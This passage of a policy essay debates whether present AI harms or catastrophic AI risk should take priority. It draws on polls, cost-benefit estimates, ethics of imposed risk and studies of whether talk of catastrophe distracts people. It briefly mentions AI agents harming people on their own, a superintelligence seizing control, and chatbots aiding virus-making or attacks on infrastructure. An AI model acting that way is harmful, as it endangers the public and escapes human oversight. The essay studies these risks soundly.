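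Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that making superintelligence safe may require a huge amount of difficult work in very little time, and that human researchers are too slow and too few to do it alone. He therefore wants AI systems to do much of it, which is why their poor judgement of research proposals matters so much.

A deadline doesn't make a problem solvable, though. If the research in the example had no chance of working, the foundation should repair the software, however soon the launch was. Research can also come too early. Nobody in 2016 could have run experiments on the AI agents of 2026, and a donor who had saved her money for those ten years could now pay for much better experiments. That was a good reason to wait when advanced AI seemed decades away, but it is much weaker now that researchers have capable systems to study and some expect far more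 dangerous ones within a few years.

The point about building institutions also supports starting early on both problems. New York City passed its hiring law in late 2021, began to apply it in July 2023, learned in December 2025 that its enforcement was failing, and improved enforcement only in 2026. If regulators of the most powerful AI systems also need five years to learn their job, a state that expects those systems to become dangerous by 2031 has to begin now, even if its first attempts are no better than New York's.

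## The argument from democratic legitimacy

A decision has *democratic legitimacy* when the people subject to it had a fair say in making it. Some critics argue that a decision to put catastrophic AI risk first would lack it. Voters can't elect or replace the researchers, donors and company executives who did most to put that risk on the public agenda. New York City enforced its hiring law badly, but voters had elected the council that passed it and could elect a different one.

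These critics often make two claims at once. The *procedural claim* is that AI companies, their funders and a small research community should not set society's priorities. The *substantive claim* is that the public, if asked, would put present harms first. Either could be true without the other. For example, the public could be entitled to set the priorities and still choose not to put present harms first.

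### Who decides which risks count

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, made the procedural claim in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023). They argued that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks count. At the time, governments were turning to AI safety researchers for answers, and Britain had just put £100 million into a task force on the newest models. The big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their existing products.

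Lazar and Nelson proposed a *sociotechnical* approach, which means studying an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Researchers studying a hospital's triage software, for example, would check how often it is wrong, but also who chose to buy it and whether nurses dare to overrule it. Lazar and Nelson thought only this approach could limit both the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. So they wanted more people to help define safety, but did not ask anyone to stop working on future dangers.

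Cremer and Kemp, who both worked at university centres that study existential risk, made a more detailed case in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They call the study of global catastrophes "vital" but object to the values behind much of it. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach the highest possible level of technology, so a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would fall in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. They doubt that many people would agree.

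They also call the field elitist, meaning that a random draw from the world's population would be very unlikely to select the same people. By 2021 the field's ideas had spread beyond academic papers to a report by the UN Secretary-General, and Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, had cited Toby Ord.

The measures experts propose against a risk also affect the public. Bostrom has discussed making everyone wear a tag with cameras and microphones, so that the state could stop anyone from using an invention that might destroy civilisation. During the Cold War, fear of a sudden attack led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear launch. Cremer and Kemp worry that people who fear extinction could justify almost any measure against it, and want voters to act as a check.

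Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe how the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell used a theorem from AI safety to argue for including more people. He and Simon Zhuang had shown that, under certain assumptions, a system set to maximise only some of the things a person values will eventually make her much worse off, because it takes resources from everything else. The same can happen to groups of people. Suppose a city has 30 nurses, ten in each of three districts, and its software is set to maximise health in only two of them. The software will move the third district's nurses to the other two, whose residents gain at the third's expense.

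By analogy, people with no say in AI policy may end up worse off for the sake of other people's safety. But the theorem assumes that the things people value are separate, as the districts' nurses are. Survival is different, because nobody can prevent human extinction for some people and not for others.

### Who pays for the research

Cremer and Kemp give illustrative, incomplete figures on funding. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had made $196 million in grants on potential risks from AI, though not all of that concerned existential risk. It had also given more than $14 million to the Oxford institute where Cremer worked. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute, which later published the pause letter. These figures are five years old, and governments have since added money, but they show how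 much the early field depended on a few rich donors.

At the workshop that Valenzuela and Harding describe, the researcher Shazeda Ahmed presented AI safety as a close community with its own online forums, career advice and prizes. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, draws on her work to argue that a "well-funded, well-connected group" increasingly sets the terms of debate. He fears that politicians who treat every AI problem as a matter of "safety" will settle for audits and reporting rules and not address the surveillance and the loss of workers' power that make AI profitable. Some people who sympathise with AI safety share part of this worry. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, an online forum post, calls the community more "structurally power-seeking" than most other advocacy groups because it works so hard to raise money, recruit students and influence governments.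 The post adds that some power-seeking is necessary to get anything done.

Concentrated funding is a good reason for suspicion, but it is not unique to work on catastrophic risk. Gebru started her research institute in 2021 with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others. Voters did not approve that funding, nor did they commission *Gender Shades*. If donors paid only for research that most people already wanted, hardly anyone would study a problem such as biased software or losing control of AI before it became well known.

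The procedural claim is much stronger when it concerns decisions that bind everyone. A company should not write the laws that govern it, or decide alone how much danger to impose on people who have not agreed. But elected legislatures in California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws on catastrophic risk, which have the same democratic standing as New York City's law on hiring software.

### Ways to give the public a say

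Cremer and Kemp propose surveys, a more varied group of researchers, and assemblies in which ordinary citizens deliberate about the futures they want. They think policies to reduce existential risk should go through such assemblies and then await wider public approval. They also expect broader participation to produce better decisions, because a varied group can notice what a uniform one misses. Such assemblies can propose sweeping changes. Those on climate change, for example, have recommended laws against ecocide.

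AI companies have consulted the public on a smaller scale. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for how a chatbot should behave and to suggest their own. Valenzuela and Harding report that a model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's and showed slightly less social bias. Researchers at Google DeepMind held discussions with women and members of ethnic minorities in the United States, and these groups also arrived at rules that differed from developers'.

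But the companies ran both exercises, and at DeepMind, researchers still wrote up the rules. Participants could influence how a chatbot talks, but they had no say in whether the company should build a more powerful one or how much it should spend on preventing bias versus preventing catastrophe.

### What the public puts first

Most Americans have a low opinion of AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random, because polls of volunteers can be badly wrong. In the Pew Research Center's survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. But someone can dislike AI without having a view on which of its dangers should come first.

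Three other American polls allow a rough comparison between present harms and catastrophe. YouGov's poll, of people who had signed up to its online panel, asked about technology in general. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, conducted by the research centre AP-NORC in late September 2026. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports a national poll released on 30 September.

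| Poll | What people had to say | Present harms | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | How concerned they were about technology's effects | Misinformation 84%, privacy 83%, children's development 79% | End of the human race 41% |
| AP-NORC, reported by Labow | How important each aim should be in the government's approach to AI | Protecting workers, about 80% | Keeping AI under human control, about 80% |
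| Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives, and how concerned they were about human survival | More harm than good, 53% | Very or somewhat concerned, 73% |

Present harms rank ahead of catastrophe in the first poll, tie with it in the second, and rank behind it in the third. The wording probably explains much of the difference. YouGov asked how concerned people were that a technology *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac asked how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who puts the chance at 5% might be unconcerned under YouGov's wording but concerned under Quinnipiac's. Also, one of Quinnipiac's two questions measures what people expect, while the other measures what worries them.

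Some worries don't fit well under either present harms or catastrophe. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a truck driver in Minnesota who imagines self-driving trucks running on the motorway all day and night, and fears for his job, which AI has not yet taken.

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The first option includes catastrophic risks, such as a person using AI to make a biological weapon. The result therefore shows whom people fear but not whether they fear present harms more, so it doesn't support the substantive claim.

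Voters who expect a catastrophe do not necessarily make it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from around the start of June. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI off their list. This is awkward for people who put catastrophe first, but it gives little support to those who put present harms first, because voters worried about deepfakes or biased software could also have named AI, and few did. A few may have counted their fear of losing a job to AI under the economy.

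British polls show similar results. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of 1,287 adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects. In a June survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026), the negative effects of AI that people named most often were fake information (81%) and the use of personal data without consent (77%). When the ONS asked about the most important issues facing the country, the top answers were the cost of living, the health service and the economy.

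Polls don't show clearly how far the warnings and break-ins of summer 2026 changed opinion. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed, from 55% in March to 53% in September. Pew's respondents had also turned against AI before the autumn. The concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one by June 2026. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, finds a recent increase in concern.

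The clearest change is among American liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share who are concerned about this risk rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%. Liberals tend to care more about discrimination, so one might have expected them to dismiss extinction as a distraction. These polls cannot show whether hearing about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms, but researchers have tested this in experiments.

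None of these questions required people to divide a fixed budget between the two problems, and AP-NORC's respondents could call every aim extremely important. The substantive claim is a guess until someone runs a good test of it, which would have people divide $100 between the problems, preferably after some time to hear the arguments.

### A public that wants AI to slow down

If a government let the public decide, AI development would probably slow down. When Quinnipiac offered Americans four options on the pace of AI, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% chose to slow down. In addition, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they delayed development. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) also finds that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it, and that most worry about models harming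 people on their own. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI at all.

A legislature that followed these majorities would restrict the most powerful systems, which is much of what people who fear a catastrophe want. Cremer and Kemp, who argue for giving the public more power but not for worrying less about extinction, might well approve. They criticize Ord's book *The Precipice* partly for recommending research into making advanced AI safe instead of delaying AI, stopping it or putting it under democratic control.

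The people in these majorities do not all have the same reason for wanting to slow AI down, though. A truck driver could vote for it to keep his job, and a safety researcher could vote for it to prevent human extinction. So the polls give a legislature a mandate for slower development but much less guidance on how to divide a research budget.

It is also unclear whether a poll or an election should count as the public's decision. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump, who won an election, has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. About two-thirds of Americans disapprove of how he has handled AI, but in Labow's figures, 39% trust neither party to do a good job with it. An election settles hundreds of issues at once, and a poll records what people think after a few seconds, so neither quite gives the public the fair say that the procedural claim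 requires.

### People whom a majority can overlook

A fair vote can still neglect the interests of a minority, and victims of present harms are often in the minority. Elected Dutch politicians were responsible for the childcare benefit rules that ruined many families. The 44,000 parents the state eventually counted as victims were about 0.25 per cent of the population, too few to decide most elections. The audience at the Stanford workshop raised the same worry about chatbot rules written by consensus, since a rule that matters only to a minority may never win enough votes.

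A common remedy is to give such people rights that no majority can vote away. But then they have a claim on the state because it wronged them, as the argument from justice holds, even if most voters care more about something else. Campaigners for a small group of victims should therefore be wary of resting their case on public opinion.

Other victims do not know they have anything to complain about. Few of the employers studied in *Null Compliance* had posted notices about hiring software. A rejected applicant who never learns that a program scored her can't tell a pollster that it treated her unfairly, so polls may understate the importance of present harms. Voters may also know little about advanced AI, which could lead them to worry too much or too little about it. Cremer and Kemp propose deliberation in response, citing evidence that people often become more concerned about a problem,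 and more willing to act, after studying it together. If that holds for AI, an assembly might come to care more about both biased software and extinction.

A national vote also excludes everyone abroad. At the workshop, Marie-Therese Png argued that companies rely on cheap labour from poorer countries whose people have almost no say in how AI develops. Mozambicans would have to live with the consequences of an American decision to speed AI up or slow it down.

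People not yet born cannot vote or answer polls. Longtermists can therefore argue that majorities will do too little about catastrophe, as they do about other harms to later generations. Cremer and Kemp reply that voters are unlikely to tolerate a disaster that could kill them too. This is a good reply if the danger is ten years away, as many now believe, but it is less reassuring if people hand over control to AI so gradually that today's voters live comfortably throughout and only those born in 2060 find that they can't take it back.

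## The case for putting catastrophic risk first on the same grounds

Someone can share the values behind all five arguments and still put catastrophic risk first. She might care most about the worst off, want policy to follow evidence and object to companies deciding for everyone else. But she might also think AI could cause a catastrophe within ten years, and the possible victims include people AI already harms, such as a family rejected by a tenant-screening program.

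People can fear a catastrophe in 2031 without agreeing with longtermists, who put great weight on preventing extinction because far more people may live in the future than are alive now.

The Dutch historian Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, bases his argument on dangers to people who are alive now. He recalls the Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995 and killed about a dozen people. Its members had also gone to Africa to look for Ebola, but never got hold of it. Bregman fears that a chatbot could help a similar group make a virus, which, unlike sarin, would spread from person to person. He cites a test in which ChatGPT did better than 94% of virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. Answering such questions is easier than doing the work, so the test does not show that a cult would succeed, but a successful attack would kill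 people who are alive now.

Many of the people at risk are very poor. About one person in ten lives in extreme poverty, so a policy that cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% would save about 80 million people on average, including about 8 million who are extremely poor. Malaria kills 8 million people in about 13 years. Even a prioritarian who cared only about the extremely poor would have a very strong reason to support such a policy, if it worked.

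### The price of a small reduction in risk

US government agencies routinely put a price on small reductions in risk. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, and economists call that sum the *value of a statistical life*. Agencies estimate it mainly from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

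The same method applies to a catastrophe. The United States has about 330 million people, so a policy that cut the chance of everyone's death by 1 in 100,000 would save 3,300 American lives on average. At $10 million each, that is worth $33 billion, without counting people in other countries or anyone not yet born.

The calculation assumes that the policy lowers the risk by that much, that all Americans face the same risk, and that a small chance of everyone dying together is just as bad as many separate small risks. It also assumes that the benefit comes immediately. If the benefit came only after ten years, and the government discounted future benefits by 7% a year, the policy would be worth about $17 billion.

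Shulman and Thornley make this argument in detail in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a 17% chance of one over the next century. If the risk is the same in every decade, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

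They then estimate that a package of measures, including AI safety research, new vaccines, testing wastewater for unfamiliar germs, and steps to make nuclear war less likely, would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. If it reduced the chance of a catastrophe by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 181,500 American lives on average. Even at $7 million a life, discounted at 7% a year, those lives would be worth $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package's benefits would exceed its cost even if future generations didn't matter.

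AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package, and most of the rest would go on preventing pandemics. The package could therefore pass the test even if the AI spending achieved nothing. On the same cautious figures, $10 billion spent on AI would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That seems a modest requirement, but nobody can check whether a research programme meets it.

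Passing a cost-benefit test also doesn't make a policy the top priority, since it shows only that the benefits exceed the costs. The package would cost about $2.2 million for each American life it saved. If a safety rule for chatbots saved 200 lives a year for $100 million, it would cost only $500,000 a life, and the government should pay for the rule first. But Shulman and Thornley think half a percentage point is a better estimate of how much the package would reduce the risk. On that estimate, the package would cost about $440,000 a life, slightly less than the rule. The ranking therefore depends on how well the package would work, and reasonable people could easily differ about that by a factor of five.

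Cost-benefit analysis answers part of the argument from democratic legitimacy. If a government treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad, it might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for bunkers, and voters would remove it from office. Under cost-benefit analysis, people would instead pay roughly what they would choose to pay for their own safety. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to accept that limit in politics, partly out of respect for their fellow citizens. An ex ante contractualist would still object, because the method sums tiny benefits across millions of people.

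### Estimates without a track record

No event has ever killed 5 billion people, so nobody can estimate the chance of one by counting past cases. Shulman and Thornley call the figures for AI "the most speculative" of those they use. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) mocks warnings of a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of extinction as round numbers with no evidence behind them. In October the AI researcher Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that "we all die" at about 50%. When informed people differ that much, some of them must be badly wrong.

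Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, adds that most predictions by people who work in AI have turned out wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. But forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In August 2021, a group of them predicted how well AI would do on four tests by the following June. AI improved so fast that two of the four results fell outside the ranges the forecasters had been 90% sure of. A poor forecasting record is a reason to be less sure of any estimate of catastrophic risk, including one close to zero.

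People who want policy to follow evidence must also decide how much evidence to require. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because sending home someone who has had one could be fatal. A criminal court does the reverse and lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price thinks AI resembles the emergency room, so people who want to set the risk aside need much better evidence than people who want to examine it.

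He compares the warnings about AI with those before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its rockets fail, but managers overruled them, and the seven people on board died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle on any flight, while engineers there estimated the chance at about 1 in 100.

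*Challenger* was lost on the space shuttles' 25th flight. The 24 safe flights before it gave the managers very little evidence about the risk, because even if the engineers were right that about 1% of flights would fail, there was a 79% chance of that many safe flights in a row (0.99²⁴). NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before retiring them in 2011. The engineers' rough estimate was far closer to that rate than the managers' target was, though neither group had a long record to go on.

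But the engineers had examined a particular part and knew how it could fail, whereas nobody can inspect a superintelligence that does not exist yet. Price concedes that the link between the experts and the danger is less direct for AI. His principle also does not determine how much to spend. A government could take the risk very seriously, find no promising way to reduce it, and spend its next million dollars on repairing medical software.

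### Imposing a risk without consent

Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and she never finds out. Most people would say he wronged her, though she lost nothing she could notice. If they are right, a company that exposes everyone to a grave risk of death wrongs them now, even if the catastrophe never comes. Corrective justice would then require the company to stop, just as it requires a company to stop using a biased program.

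Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with imposing a risk. John Oberdiek argues that it takes away a person's safe options. On his view, the stranger lost the option of sleeping safely that night, even though the gun did not fire. Stephen Perry denies that a risk of harm is itself a harm, so on his view she lost nothing. But the man may have acted wrongly even if he did not harm her. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in a passage that Price quotes, points out that the law has charges for reckless driving and reckless endangerment because we expect people to consider what their mistakes could cause.

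If every risk required the consent of those exposed, driving would be forbidden. Sven Ove Hansson, who has written widely on the ethics of risk, proposes a less strict test, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger each other, but nearly all gain by being able to travel. AI seems to fail this test when a few thousand people get rich by developing a technology that might kill everyone else, who had no say in it.

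A company could reply that everyone stands to gain from AI. A woman with incurable cancer might have a better chance of surviving if AI develops quickly, even if AI also has a 5% chance of killing her. A government that slowed it down would then increase her risk of death, also without her consent. Eight billion people will never agree on one speed, so requiring everybody's consent would rule out every speed. People can instead demand a fair way of deciding. An elected legislature could perhaps accept a risk on behalf of its own citizens, though not for people abroad.

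The argument still depends on the risk being grave, since a company that ran a one in ten billion chance of catastrophe would probably wrong nobody. But a critic can rely on the company's own estimate, just as the man with the revolver would be to blame if he believed it was loaded, even if it had been empty all along. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, an essay in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, makes this argument in its title. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, likewise accuses AI companies of disregarding public safety.

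AI companies often answer that a less careful rival would build the same thing if they stopped. This defence works only if their participation makes everyone safer, and the public has little way to check whether it does. Even if the defence fails, the duty to stop the work falls on the companies and on the governments that could stop them. A foundation that has imposed no risk on anyone owes no more to the victims of this wrong than to the parents whom the Dutch tax authority ruined.

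### The people with the least protection

The poorest people would probably die in the greatest numbers in an AI catastrophe, unless it killed everyone. Shulman and Thornley assume for simplicity that everyone is equally likely to die, but they also expect a major nuclear war to kill billions, largely through famine. People who already spend most of their income on food would have the least to fall back on. An engineered virus would be more dangerous for someone who cannot work from home and lives a day's journey from a hospital. If hackers used AI to shut down a city's water supply, families with a car and savings could leave.

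The claim that an AI catastrophe would hurt the poor most is inferred from how other disasters affect them, and nobody has yet measured it for AI. But it is quite plausible, and it makes it harder to argue that giving priority to the worst off favours present harms. Buolamwini's concern for people whom hospitals and landlords turn away applies equally to people who would be last to get a vaccine.

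Bregman describes another way the poor could lose most. Rulers used to need their subjects' taxes and their sons as soldiers, so they had to bargain with their subjects, who over time won the vote. In many countries with a lot of oil, the government can fund itself from oil and has less reason to listen to anyone. He fears that AI could have the same effect everywhere if machines did most of the work. People who have only their labour to bargain with would lose their influence, perhaps for good. He admits that Norway and Alaska managed their oil well, so this outcome is not inevitable. People would also lose control to the owners of AI, and a company could cause this even if its systems did exactly what it told them.

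### The argument on the political left

Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes an earlier piece in *The Nation* which held that AI knows things only as a calculator knows that 2 plus 3 is 5. In September 2026, however, the magazine published Futrelle's call for fear and aggressive regulation. He was surprised that so many progressive critics had dismissed that summer's break-ins as marketing. He also passed on a warning from people who doubt that AI will soon take over that criminals could direct a similar swarm of agents at government websites or the machines that control water treatment plants. Criminals could do this even if AI has no desires of its own.

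Others on the left agreed. Two weeks later, *The Nation* published *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026), which describes possible routes to extinction. On the progressive news site Common Dreams, a veteran campaigner against war and racism called the race to build more powerful AI "the most urgent threat humanity faces". *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) makes a socialist case for taking the danger seriously. Phillips reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced research until the United States had strict safety rules, and direct the government to seek international treaties.

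Many of their allies thought they had fallen for an advertisement. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that company insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their work is supremely important and needs enormous investment. Serazio makes a similar point in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), and Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that the threat of an apocalypse misdirects opposition and regulation. Critics call such warnings *criti-hype*, a term the scholar Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it.

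An executive's financial interest is a good reason to discount what he says. There is much less reason to discount independent academics, or an employee who attacks his company as he resigns, and Futrelle asks how such an attack could be marketing. Some executives also have little to gain from warning of danger. The heads of Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, whose companies also make a great deal of money from AI, have mostly played the danger down. A warning can be true even if a company profits from it, and Phillips points out that there really was a wolf in the story of the boy who cried wolf.

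Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, is sure that AI will not exterminate humanity, but he suggests that the fear of it may strengthen the movement against the big technology companies. The software engineer Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, worries instead that a handful of companies will use fear to lock everyone else out of the technology. Like Futrelle, he also worries about AI-powered attacks on fragile infrastructure.

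Whether Duncan is right depends heavily on the policy. If a government required a $50 million licence, the largest companies could easily pay for it but their smaller rivals could not. A ban on superintelligence would restrict the largest companies most, since few others could afford to build it. But the government would need new powers to inspect data centres, and it might keep those powers after the danger had passed.

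Bregman opposes a general halt because he thinks developers would move, first from California to Texas and then to Abu Dhabi. He wants governments to hire more AI experts and agree on treaties, and he wants Europe to build far more computing power of its own so that a few American companies do not control everything. That would spread control more widely, but it could also bring more competitors into the race to build advanced AI. Shulman and Thornley warn that companies and countries in such a race may cut corners on safety, so a policy that made AI less of a monopoly could make a catastrophe more likely.

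## The view that the two kinds of harm need not compete

The claim that present harms should come first matters only if effort spent on one kind of harm is lost to the other, and some people think little is lost. If governments hired more AI experts, as Bregman wants, those experts could test a model for racial bias one week and for its ability to help design a virus the next. Replying to *Nature*'s editorial against talk of doomsday, Price asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, "and indeed their connections". The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes its terms from economics, where complements are goods used together, like printers and ink, and substitutes are goods used in place of each other, like butter and margarine.

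Worries about present AI harms and worries about a future catastrophe could complement each other, either because the same remedy often reduces both kinds of harm or because present harms make a catastrophe more likely.

### Remedies that serve both ends

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that regulating current harms may also reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe. Liability law is a plausible example. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of British MPs and peers, complains in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI developers can too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Suppose the law made a developer pay when its model discriminated against job applicants or its agent broke into a hospital's network. The developer would then need people who test models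 before release and managers who listen to them, and the same people could also look for more dangerous behaviour. The committee was mainly concerned with equality, privacy and redress.

Other remedies help with only one of the two problems. Swoboda and colleagues mention removing bias from a model's training data, which might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A ban on superintelligence would not change today's hiring software.

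Even when one remedy addresses both kinds of harm, someone must still choose how to spend any additional money. Suppose a country could set up separate inspectorates for bias and for catastrophic risk at £7 million each, or a joint one for £10 million. The joint inspectorate would save £4 million, which is a good reason to choose it. But if it later received another £100,000, its director would have to decide whether to hire a specialist in employment discrimination or one in biological weapons.

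### Present harms that build up into a catastrophe

*Existential risk factor* is Toby Ord's term for something that may not be an existential catastrophe itself but makes one more likely or leaves people less able to respond. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might push them to build or use more dangerous weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI systems already in use can produce such factors.

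AI could raise the risk of an existential catastrophe without being superintelligent. Social media companies, for instance, use AI to choose what people see, and it often favours posts that make them angry. This can spread false information and deepen political divisions. Fewer people may then follow health advice in the next pandemic, and politicians may find it harder to agree on laws against any large danger. Rivalry over AI could also tempt developers to skip safety checks, or make a nuclear first strike more likely. AI surveillance might help a repressive government stay in power permanently, which Ord would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

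The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this kind of danger *accumulative* in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). Smaller harms weaken a society over many years, until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. The paper contrasts this with a *decisive* catastrophe, which comes from one overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence seizing control.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer their argument as a hypothesis and do not estimate how large these effects are. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a virus appears this decade which will kill everyone unless governments contain it. Containment fails 40% of the time if people trust health officials, and 50% of the time if false information has destroyed that trust. The false information then raises the chance of extinction from 0.8% to 1%, so restoring trust would save 16 million lives on average. That would be a huge benefit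 from work on a present harm, but a programme that halved the chance of the virus appearing would save 40 million, so it should still come first if the two cost the same.

The argument also favours some present harms over others. Disinformation and mass surveillance could plausibly weaken a society's defences, but a screening program that rejects one tenant seems unlikely to raise the risk of extinction. If campaigners borrow this argument, it may direct money away from the people they set out to help.

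### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

Buolamwini and the *Noema* essay suggested that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk changes what ordinary readers worry about.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate risks such as bias, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various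 outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They did not consistently make people worry less about immediate risks, and in February they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those by 0.18 points. In June, participants rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones but gave both about the same score for impact. The similar impact scores are surprising if one of the outcomes is the end of humanity, and they are a reason not to treat these scores as a careful ranking.

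One result does suggest distraction. In the May experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three or four false positives on average even if there were no real effects. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold, and the larger June experiment found no such drop. The May result may well have been chance, though a small effect remains possible.

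The experiments cannot show what happens when attention is scarce. Participants could rate every risk highly, but an editor can fit only a few stories on the front page. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones, which is more cautious than her paper's title. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the finding as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but says that funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

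People who fear a catastrophe may have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), writing from advocacy groups, argue that messages centred on existential risk have not mobilised the public for long. They report that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health.

### Attention, money and the missing comparison

Swoboda and colleagues examine the distraction argument one premise at a time. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the conclusion. As they reconstruct it, critics claim that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that do not exist yet. For each of these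 effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played dangers down. Companies also still respond when their current products embarrass them. In 2024 Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor also acted on a present harm that year, signing bills on deepfakes while vetoing SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk.

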